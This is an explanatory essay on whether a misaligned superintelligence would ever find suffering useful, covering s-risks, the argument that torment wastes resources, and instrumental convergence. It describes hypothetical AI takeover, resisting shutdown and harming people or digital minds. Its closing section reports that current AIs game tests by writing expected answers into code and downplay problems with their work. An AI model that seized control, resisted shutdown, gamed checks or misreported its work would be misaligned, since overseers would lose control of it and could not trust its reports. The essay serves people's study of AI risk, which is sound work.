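# Whether suffering would ever be useful to a goal-directed superintelligence

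## What it means for suffering to be useful to an AI

A superintelligence would be a mind far more capable than any human one. Much of the writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what such a mind would do if it had goals its makers did not intend, and the most discussed outcome is human extinction. A smaller body of work concerns futures in which people, animals or artificial minds go on living and suffer. A common reply is that an AI with the wrong goals would kill or ignore people but not torment them, because causing suffering takes resources that the AI could put to better use for almost any goal. Whether this reply is sound depends on what it means for suffering to be useful to such an AI, which requires defining a few terms.

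### Goals and takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes chess programs, as well as corporations, which are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Bostrom added that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, so "agent" may describe it better than "tool". A goal-directed superintelligence, then, is an AI that is far more capable than humans and chooses its actions by how well they serve its goals.

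Nick Bostrom's example was an AI whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips are its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Steel, electricity and factories are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they lead to paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) bases two theses on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. One of these is staying in existence, since the AI can't make paperclips if someone switches it off.

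People would presumably try to switch off the AI in the paperclip story. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. In a misaligned takeover, an AI with goals its makers did not intend seizes effectively all power from humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats loss of human control as a risk that could be as severe as extinction, and notes that opinions on its probability vary. The paperclip AI goes on to turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. It acts without malice, and suffering counts neither for nor against any of its plans.

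Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, questioned this picture of AI motivation on several grounds, including moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If there are, a sufficiently intelligent AI might see that suffering is bad and avoid it for that reason. Bostrom answered that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. This establishes only that such an agent is possible, and the question of whether suffering would be useful is about agents of this kind.

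### Means, by-product and end

Suffering is a means when the suffering itself helps an agent's plan succeed. It is a by-product when it only accompanies something useful, and an end when the agent's final goal includes suffering or conditions that amount to it.

We can tell a means from a by-product by imagining that the suffering is removed without any effort, while everything else stays the same. If the plan's expected success falls, the suffering was contributing something, either as a means or as an end. If expected success stays the same or rises, the suffering was a by-product. It would rise if, for example, distress was slowing a worker down, and the agent would then prefer to be rid of the suffering. To separate ends from means, we can imagine that whatever the suffering was bringing about is supplied in some other way. If the agent still wants the suffering, it wants it as an end.

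The words "at no cost" matter because suffering that is only a by-product can be as hard to get rid of as suffering that serves as a means. Suppose a plan that uses suffering workers yields 100 units of whatever the agent values, and would still yield 100 if the suffering disappeared by magic. The suffering is then a by-product. But if designing workers who do not suffer would use up 2 units, leaving 98, an agent indifferent to suffering would keep the suffering to save those 2 units. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group devoted to the subject, makes the same point in stronger form, that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit.

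Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work out a formal relative of this test. They imagine the outcome guaranteed, where the removal test has it deleted. Roughly, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is another policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values π would have given it],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. In words, once Y is going to happen anyway, the agent has no more reason to prefer π. Their Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Promise Bob the money regardless and he puts the matches away. Promise him that the car will be destroyed regardless and he still lights the fire. So he intends the payment and merely foresees the loss of the car. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path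 runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something its utility depends on. Means and ends both lie on such a path. A by-product may lie off it, like the loss of Alice's car, or on it, like distress that slows a worker down and so lowers the agent's success. A causal path is therefore necessary for intention but does not prove it.

One can apply a version of this test by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether behaviour changes. In CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin, one trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin. But the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended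 to teach him how.

Moral philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Although this section is about predicting what an agent would do, not judging what is permissible, the philosophers' puzzle cases still apply.

### Four cases

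A dentist drilling a tooth would lose nothing if the pain vanished and the drilling went on, so the pain is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a different dentist, who probes the teeth and instructs the patient to "tell me where it hurts". If removing the suffering also removed the signal that locates the bad tooth, the dentist wouldn't know which tooth to treat, so the pain would be a means. If the signal remained, perhaps as a harmless tingle, the patient could point to the tooth just as well, and the dentist wouldn't need the pain. Suffering and signal arrive together in human nerves, but they might not in a designed mind.

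An interrogator hurts a prisoner until the prisoner talks. The suffering is a means, because the prisoner has no reason to talk without it, and not an end, because the interrogator would stop if he got the information some other way. The case is harder if he hurts one prisoner to make another talk. The second prisoner talks because he believes the first is suffering, and a good enough actor could produce that belief. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a bombing with this structure, due to Mark Johnston and David Lewis. The enemy's commanders see only a screen that registers an enormous blast over one of their cities, and they surrender. The deaths play no part in causing the surrender, since the commanders respond only to the blast. Delaney had once tried to count such deaths as intended, as part of a package the pilot chooses. He came to think this argument proved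 too much, because it would also make the foreseen deaths in every ordinary bombing intended. By the removal test, suffering that others need only believe in is a by-product of making them believe it. It will still occur wherever faking it takes more resources than causing it, or where the other side can check whether it is real.

The battery cage, a crowded wire cage for laying hens, is the easiest of the four. The farmer uses the hen for her eggs, but her distress doesn't help produce them. If it were removed and the cage and feed stayed the same, the farmer would lose nothing. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, distinguished harm that comes to victims because an agent deliberately involves them in its purposes, and observed that the harm itself need not be useful to the agent. An AI could likewise have a use for people, or for minds it makes, but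 no use for their pain.

Some sadists want the victim's suffering as an end in itself. Others want the pleasure they get from it, so the suffering is at most a means, and a drug or a convincing actor would suit them as well. The difference matters for an AI because a final goal of causing suffering and a final goal of getting some internal reward call for different actions once the AI can produce the reward directly.

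*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fifth case, which is closer to machines. An imagined developer, OpenMind, makes an artificial mind called Emma suffer to test whether she would stay aligned through the kinds of suffering she might experience in use. The suffering is a means, because OpenMind can't test how Emma behaves while suffering without making her suffer. An AI that builds lesser AIs to work for it might have the same reason to make them suffer.

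People may wrongly see purpose in all these cases. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and nearly everyone disapproves of torment. This is a reason to apply the test rather than trust a first impression.

### S-risks

Suffering could be useful to an AI on any scale, down to one prisoner in one room. The term s-risk, short for suffering risk, is for the largest scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish these types of outcome:

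- Astronomical suffering outcome: at some time, a fraction of the population suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that even this fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- Net suffering outcome: at some time, more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
- Pan-generational net suffering outcome: the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

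The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper gives an example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. With one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, this is an astronomical suffering outcome but far from a net suffering outcome. Suppose instead that 60 in every 100 lives in one era are miserable, and that later eras hold a thousand times as many lives, nearly all of them happy. The first era is a net suffering outcome, but history as a whole is not a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

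An alternative definition, from the same 2016 paper, requires the suffering to be significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. If the expected suffering is already vast, an event could add many times the suffering of Earth's history and still not count as an s-risk. Writers also disagree about how s-risks relate to existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks, whereas the case of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings is meant as an s-risk that is not an existential risk.

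The established way to sort s-risks is by how they come about. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) calls them incidental when an efficient way to reach some goal creates suffering that nobody is trying to cause, agential when an agent actively wants to cause harm, and natural when no powerful agent is involved. These classes do not match the division of suffering into means, by-product and end.

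| Source of suffering | Role of the suffering | Established class |
|---|---|---|
| Farming-like production on a vast scale | By-product | Incidental |
| Pain signals in learning machines | Means, if the pain itself does the teaching | Incidental |
| Experiments on minds | Means or by-product, depending on the experiment | Incidental |
| Threats in a conflict | Means, if the suffering itself has to be real | Agential |
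| Sadism and hatred | Usually an end | Agential |
| Wild animals on other planets | None, since no agent plans it | Natural |

Suffering as a means thus falls on both sides of Baumann's main distinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* likewise classes conflicts between AIs as agential even when the AIs use harm only as a tactic. To judge an argument about wasted resources, it is more useful to ask whether the suffering is a means, a by-product or an end than to use this distinction. The argument applies to means and by-products, which might have a substitute that uses fewer resources, but much less to ends, because an agent that wants suffering does not waste resources by producing it.

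### People alive now and minds made later

It also matters whether those suffering would be people alive now or minds made later. There are about eight billion people alive now, and a future AI would not have designed them and would have to feed and house them to keep them. Minds made later could be made in whatever number and design suited the AI, and Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises the possibility that billions or trillions of them could suffer as a side effect of the process that optimizes their performance.

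Sotala and Gloor discuss two forms that useful suffering could take. Suffering subroutines are working parts of a larger computer system that can themselves suffer, such as worker programs that feel pain when they fail. Mind crime is Bostrom's term for wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computation, for instance simulated people whom an AI creates to study human psychology and then deletes. Both presuppose that digital minds can suffer, which is disputed.

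The answer may differ for living creatures and digital minds. If an AI killed everyone in its first week of power, no one alive today would be left to torment, but it might still use suffering digital minds to run its factories. If digital minds cannot suffer, only living creatures are at risk, and an AI might keep them as experimental subjects or hostages.

### The question in its exact form

Suffering is useful to an agent, in the broad sense, if the agent's best plan that involves suffering has a higher expected success than its best plan that involves none. Whether this is true depends on the agent's goals, capabilities and surroundings, so the question is which combinations of the three make it true. This definition covers suffering used as a means, and also suffering that is a by-product the agent could avoid only by achieving less of its goal, as in the 2-unit example above.

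Whether suffering is useful to an AI depends on its goals, capability and surroundings. A satiable goal, such as protecting a single object, can be almost fully met with few resources, so an agent with such a goal gives up little by using resources for other things. In a near miss, the AI's goals are almost what humans wanted but wrong in a way that makes the result terrible, and suffering may then be part of the goal. A more capable AI has more painless substitutes available, but it can also create more minds. A threat is a commitment to do something bad for oneself and worse for another unless the other complies, so an AI with no rivals and no surviving humans has nobody to threaten.

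A single case in which suffering would be useful is enough to refute the claim that it never would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper relies on this reasoning, since many routes lead to astronomical suffering and an indifferent AI needs only one of them to be worth taking. This is a good argument against "never", but each route has to be examined separately to settle how probable such a case is and whether it would require one suffering mind or 10²⁵.

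## The argument that suffering wastes resources

An AI that is indifferent to people may still have a use for their atoms. Yudkowsky (2008) gave this idea its best-known form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, writing that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you" and simply has other uses for the matter in your body. He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange the solar system unopposed, so it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

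This argument implied that the AI would kill people, but not yet that it would refrain from tormenting them. By 2016 Yudkowsky was putting it in economic terms, in a list of statements he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. One was that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by not putting a resource to its next best use. An AI that wants paperclips gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan (2016) agreed with this statement, though he doubted that AI would gain capability suddenly and thought "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry. It takes little more to reach the claim about suffering. If keeping a person alive means fewer paperclips, then so does keeping her alive to torment her, and the torment doesn't produce any.

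In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as a fate worse than death, meaning any AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wrote that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", and that fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect AIs to develop lifeless goals only loosely connected with their training. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5* says that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* makes the same point about flourishing people. Both pages reply to people who hope that an AI would look after us, but the reasoning works just as well against the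 fear that it would torture us, since a suffering person is rarely the most efficient solution either.

### The premises

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most goals that a misaligned AI might have do not mention sentient beings.
2. Keeping a being alive and suffering takes matter, energy and attention.
3. For nearly any goal, those resources have a better use.
4. A superintelligence finds the better use and takes it.

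Therefore a misaligned superintelligence will by default kill people or neglect them, and will not torment them.

The first premise is there to exclude suffering as an end, and the other three to exclude suffering as a means. Suppose the AI controls resources R, and V(R) is how well it can do by its goal with them. If it uses an amount r of these resources on suffering minds, and their suffering contributes b to the goal, it gains by doing so only if

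b > V(R) − V(R − r).

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost. Proponents of the argument think that b is usually zero, in which case any opportunity cost, however small, means that suffering wastes resources. If b is even slightly above zero, whether suffering wastes resources depends on how large the opportunity cost is.

### Counting possible goals

One argument for the first premise is that if we know nothing about an AI's final goal, we might treat every possible goal as equally likely. The AI could want paperclips, staples, prime numbers or some particular arrangement of molecules, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals mention sentient beings. But that fraction depends on how we list the goals. If we divide them into goals about minds and goals about everything else, and treat the two groups as equally likely, the fraction is one half. There are also infinitely many possible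 goals, and no probability distribution makes infinitely many separate goals equally likely.

The simplicity argument avoids this difficulty by giving simple goals more weight. The usual rule gives each goal a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so every extra bit halves the weight. If specifying a goal about suffering minds takes 100 more bits than specifying some physical pattern, its weight is lower by a factor of about 10³⁰. A difference like this is plausible because the program has to define both a mind and suffering, and nobody has a precise definition of either. Yudkowsky's claim about small targets is an argument of this type. He reasoned that a result worse than death requires the AI to single out particular outcomes of very low value, which most simple goals don't do.

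But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A paperclip is also complicated to describe in terms of particle positions, so in that language the argument counts against paperclips almost as much as against pain. A neural network trained on human writing may have concepts that let it specify pain as briefly as it specifies a paperclip, in which case the 100-bit difference disappears.

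A goal and its opposite are also almost equally simple. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI containing an exact description of human values, V, is close in design to an AI that pursues −V, since adding the minus sign takes very few extra bits. Similarly, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34. We don't worry much about the calculator and simply try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. But he thought that when an error could lead to fates worse than death, we should prefer to avoid designs close to the dangerous one altogether. He also worried about extortion, since the worst outcome according to V is the most effective threat against an AI that pursues V.

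A more basic objection is that training does not draw goals at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against this style of counting in general. He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmailing and murdering her as options, most ways of reassigning the numbers give a crime the highest value. That does not make him any more likely to commit one, because his values were not assigned at random.

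Thorstad uses this argument against people who predict that AIs will seek power, but it equally weakens the reassuring count of possible goals in the first premise. Adding staples and prime numbers to a list of possible goals lowers the fraction that involve people, but it doesn't change the chance that the AI a company actually builds will have a goal involving people. Companies train AIs on human writing and on tasks that humans want done, so the resulting goals probably involve people more often than random goals would.

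An AI that cared slightly about people could treat them well or badly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers an AI that picks up millions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", to which it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe. A footnote adds that such an AI would care about Hell about as much as about Heaven, unless it leaned towards things people speak well of. Even while acting on its preference for people getting what they want, the AI might build them a small world full of pain and cruelty, because it would fulfil their wishes for spite and vengeance along with their nobler ones. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, suggests that an AI might preserve humans only after editing out loneliness, or music, much as we might edit parasitic wasps to spare their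 prey. These scenarios are illustrations, and the supplement's guess is that AIs will not care about us even this much.

The first premise is therefore fairly safe as a claim about which goals are possible, but much less safe as a claim about which are likely. The claim about likely goals requires something like Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AIs end up with goals only loosely related to their training.

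### The cost of a suffering mind

Nobody disputes the second premise for living people, who need food, air, warmth and space, and would also have to be guarded. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart is probably easier than watching them forever. Tormented people would have every reason to try to build a rival, so keeping them alive would also take the resources needed to stop them.

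If the AI is keeping people for some other reason, letting them suffer may save resources, because a person who lives well needs more space, medicine and variety. Digital minds, if they can suffer, may also do so without using extra resources. When a program suffers while doing useful work, the AI needs every step of the computation for the work anyway. The second premise therefore holds only when the suffering requires a being that would not otherwise exist.

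### Better uses for the same resources

The third premise depends on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, applied to matter and energy, since an AI with more of them can do more of nearly anything. Soares recalled once calculating that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. He added that an AI could do both. If it enclosed the sun to collect all the light, the Earth would freeze. Billions of people would presumably suffer as they died, so the argument's default outcome includes suffering, but that suffering would end with their deaths.

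Whether a better use is available depends on what the AI can do. Soares observed that humans have not taken cows apart for spare parts partly because we don't yet know how to reassemble the parts into something more useful to us than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the automobile was invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Similarly, an AI early in its rise might need people's labour or knowledge and have no better use for their atoms yet. The third premise is most plausible for an AI at the limits of technology and less so for one still approaching them.

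#### Thorstad's and Gallow's criticisms

Recent philosophical work casts doubt on instrumental convergence itself, at least in the form that predicts a takeover. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often run together:

- Goal realization: resources, power and a few other things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.
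- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful to an AI does not show that it would sacrifice everything else for power.

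Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021, which Thorstad examines at length. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, γ is the weight it gives to later rewards, and E averages over the rewards the states might carry. Power is thus roughly how well an agent can expect to do from s onwards, across the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. An agent that is switched off can only stay off. A room with two states to move between offers more options, so under most shufflings the agent does better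 to enter the room than to let someone switch it off. They conjectured from this that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states. An agent can wander there forever counting sheep, but it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than any room, so by the same theorem most agents should go there and stay. If they would, then we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they would not, because any sensible agent can see that the options are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents do.

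The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in *Instrumental divergence*. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow shows that few instrumental goals are convergent under three constraints on what we may assume about an AI's desires. An agent may well favour keeping its options open, but disempowering humans might close some options by leaving it with fewer other agents to interact with.

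All this does little harm to the central idea of the waste argument, which depends only on goal realization. Thorstad does not dispute that resources are useful for many goals, and torment doesn't become useful because an AI wants less than we feared. The criticism does make death a less likely default and neglect a more likely one, because an AI that does not want everything might leave people where they are. It also leaves the AI with more resources to spare. An AI that uses every atom has nothing left over for cruelty, whereas an AI that is content with less could spare resources for a small cruelty as easily as for a small kindness. On balance, the criticism weakens the waste argument slightly. It also makes takeover less likely, which reduces the need for the argument. Once a takeover has happened, though, the criticism has less force, because an AI that has seized all power from humans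 was evidently willing to pursue power that far.

Thorstad is optimistic for a different reason. He expects advanced AIs to understand morality well enough to reject monstrous plans. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person several tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Russell's example is also a problem for the third premise, regardless of GPT-4o's answer, because an AI with that goal has no better use for living human bodies than to make them ill. Its drive to use every resource efficiently, which is supposed to prevent suffering, therefore leads it to cause suffering.

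#### Small preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that he should talk about quantities. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. He listed several things to which humanity would willingly devote more than a trillionth of its resources, such as helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. In the inequality above, b doesn't have to be large when so few resources are at stake.

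Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why an *utterly* indifferent AI would kill us. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but expected it to build an optimized copy of humanity rather than keep the original. This concession matters because the waste argument is close to conclusive when b is exactly zero but otherwise depends on detailed numbers. Christiano was mostly considering preferences about whether people live or die. The same arithmetic applies to a slight preference that they suffer, though he gave no reason to expect one.

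### Hurried, divided and irrational agents

The fourth premise, that a superintelligence finds the better use and takes it, assumes that it has time to look. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a couple of days faster hardly increases the resources the AIs will eventually have in total, but it can give one of them a much larger share. An AI in that position has to use whatever works now. If hurting people gets a result today and a painless method would take a month to develop, it may not be able to wait. Christiano also expected that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and might carry out its threats. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2008 could do without blackmail only because nobody could oppose it.

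Soares, unlike Christiano, did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If Soares is right, the period of hurry will end soon and the fourth premise will be true from then on, whereas on Christiano's view AIs could be making wasteful and harmful choices under pressure for much longer.

Rational agents can also waste resources together that none of them would waste alone. Suppose two AIs each hold 50 units of resources and use 10 of them to arm against the other. Both end up with 40, and both would prefer that neither had armed. But if either disarmed alone, it would lose more than 10 units to its rival, so neither does. Greater intelligence would remove this waste only if it helped them reach and enforce an agreement. If hurting people or digital minds gives one side an advantage, some of the 10 units may go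 toward hurting them.

An AI may also have conflicting goals. Christiano suspected that most minds do not have very simple or coherent preferences, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI whose useful strategies have become mixed with its final goals, leaving it with something a little like curiosity. Such an AI might keep running painful experiments long after the results had stopped being useful for anything else. If it would defend the experiments on reflection, it has come to want them, and the first premise, about which goals AIs have, fails. Otherwise the experiments look like a mistake, and the fourth premise seems to fail.

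The remaining possibility is irrationality, such as a bad habit that the AI has never examined. A superintelligence should be good at finding its own errors, and it has a reason to correct any that waste resources. But that reason is weaker when the waste is smaller. A habit that wastes a tenth of the AI's resources will not last long, but if a habit wastes only a trillionth, fixing it might never save enough to justify the search.

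### What indifference leaves open

If all four premises are true, the AI has no reason to torment anyone, but it also has no reason to spare anyone. By the same reasoning, preventing the suffering that its projects cause would be a waste even if it took only one paperclip, just as it was for the agent that let its workers suffer to save 2 units.

The argument therefore covers only suffering that the AI would have to use extra resources to produce. This is probably why people who work on s-risks can accept much of it and still worry. In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but still lists the exploitation of future minds among the ways an s-risk could arise. When minds suffer while doing something useful, the AI would have to divert resources from its other goals to relieve their suffering, but not to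 let it continue.

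## How large the waste is, and for which goals it matters

The resources needed to keep people alive are easiest to judge by comparing them first with a star's energy output, and then with all the galaxies a superintelligence could eventually reach.

### The cost of keeping people

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 8 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which means that people would use

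(8 × 10¹¹ W) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

of its output, or two parts in a million billion. This covers only the energy that people's bodies use. Crops waste most of the sunlight that falls on them, and people also need warmth, air and shelter. If we allow a thousand times as much energy for all this, or 100 kilowatts per person, the share rises to two parts in a trillion.

Leaving the Earth as it is would take about 200 times the allowance above. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It compares an AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for the Earth to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving you $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault doesn't send you the $77, because the fact that a sum is small is not in itself a reason to give it away.

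For an AI that plans to spread beyond the solar system, the main loss from keeping people alive is delay rather than energy. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI might, for instance, have to put people in shelters before its industry boiled the oceans. He thought the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads, or brain scans that run on computers, might use about a trillionth. Christiano's earlier guess of a billionth to a trillionth covers the same range.

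Cosmology provides a partial check on these figures. The expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the region we can still affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, and an AI could wait five years before it lost a billionth. In absolute terms the loss is enormous, about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. Ord assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model implies. His calculation doesn't cover how long the delay would be, for which we have only Greenblatt's and Christiano's judgement.

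### What a slight reason can buy

An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could have if it is delayed by a month. A slight reason to keep people in good conditions, or in bad ones, would outweigh that loss.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is fairly likely to have some small motive to keep people alive, perhaps because outside parties would compensate it for doing so, and unlikely to actively want to harm them. So torment isn't probable just because keeping people alive would take few resources. But the resources required would do very little to deter an AI that had even a weak reason to hurt them.

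How weak the reason can be depends on what "slight" means. Suppose an AI values each galaxy at 1 and humanity's survival at 0.01. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, which it values more than humanity's survival, so it will not wait. Suppose instead that the AI will devote a billionth of whatever it has to keeping people alive. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, it will give up as many as 20 of them, so it will accept a month's delay. Greenblatt has the second AI in mind. The first also has a preference about people, but that preference is tiny compared with the value it places on the galaxies it could reach. A taste for cruelty could likewise take either form, and only a taste that grows with the AI's resources would reliably affect its choices when whole galaxies are at stake.

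Greenblatt also describes three situations in which a small motive to spare people would not be enough. AIs might be in the kind of race that Christiano described. An AI might never get round to acting on a tiny priority, just as human organizations rarely act on theirs. Or an AI might be impatient. If it halves the value it puts on an outcome for every year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces that value by nearly 6 per cent, about three billion times more than Ord's figure implies. All three situations would also get in the way of a small motive for cruelty. For example, an AI too impatient to accept a month's delay to save people would not accept one to round them up for torment.

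### Maximizers and protectors

These figures apply to an AI whose goal has no upper limit. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, considered how the outcome changes with the goal, an idea he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Gloor had listed several ways an uncontrolled AI might create vast suffering, including worker programs, simulations and wars with other AIs. In each, little of the suffering would be in the things the AI was ultimately trying to make. If an AI's goal were to make paperclips, for example, the machinery and computations involved in making them might suffer, but the paperclips would not.

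A paperclip maximizer has a reason to run few such computations, since they use resources that could go to paperclips. Gloor contrasted it with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe, and with an AI whose only goal is its own reward signal. These goals can be satisfied with few resources, which leaves nearly all of the AI's resources free for simulations and precautions, some of which may contain suffering.

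A made-up example gives an idea of how large the difference could be. Suppose that each AI can put a share x of its resources into precautions, such as guarding against rivals and predicting what they will do, and that the chance of disaster is then 10⁻⁶/x. The maximizer turns everything else into paperclips, so it chooses x to maximize

(1 − 10⁻⁶/x)(1 − x),

and the best choice is x = 10⁻³, a thousandth of its resources. The protector has no use for the remaining 1 − x. It maximizes 1 − 10⁻⁶/x alone, which is highest when x = 1. It spends a thousand times as much as the maximizer in order to lower its risk from one in a thousand to one in a million. The exact formula doesn't matter much. As long as additional precautions help at all, the protector will keep adding them.

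A protector also responds to weaker reasons than a maximizer does. Giving up a billionth of its resources loses the maximizer about a billionth of its paperclips, but it raises the protector's risk of failure by only about 10⁻¹⁵, so a reason a million times weaker is enough to change what the protector does. This could be good or bad for people. A protector with even the faintest dislike of suffering would switch to painless methods that a maximizer with the same dislike might reject because they use too many resources. But a protector with no such dislike has no reason to switch, and it builds far more of the computations that might suffer.

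*Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why an AI whose goal needs so little might still take everything. People can get enough oxygen, but they have other desires that can't be satisfied, so their desires as a whole can't be either. An AI could similarly have thousands of modest preferences and one that is never satisfied. It might also never be certain that it had succeeded, or want to defend something until the end of time. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use extra energy to become more certain that it was red and to stop anyone from painting it blue.

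These cases differ in what the AI does with its spare resources. If one of its preferences is insatiable, it uses them to pursue that preference and behaves much like a maximizer. If it is uncertain or afraid of attack, it uses them for checking and defence, as Gloor's protector does. The supplement suggests that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one is to be hard to satisfy, so pure protectors may be rare. Defences also don't have to contain minds, so a protector could fill a galaxy with telescopes and armour plating without causing any suffering.

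Gloor added the caveat in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with. A maximizer could offer to help guard the protector's paperclip in return for most of the protector's galaxies, and both would gain. The protector would then use its resources to make paperclips for the maximizer, again leaving little for anything else. This trade requires a maximizer, so it couldn't happen if the protector were the only AI with any power.

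#### Reward-seeking in present AI systems

One of Gloor's two examples, the AI that wants its own reward signal, looks more realistic now than in 2016. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing the expected answers to tests into their code or downplaying problems with their work. Misalignment in practice increasingly resembles a desire to do well in training and evaluations, and many AIs with that desire would take little or nothing to satisfy.

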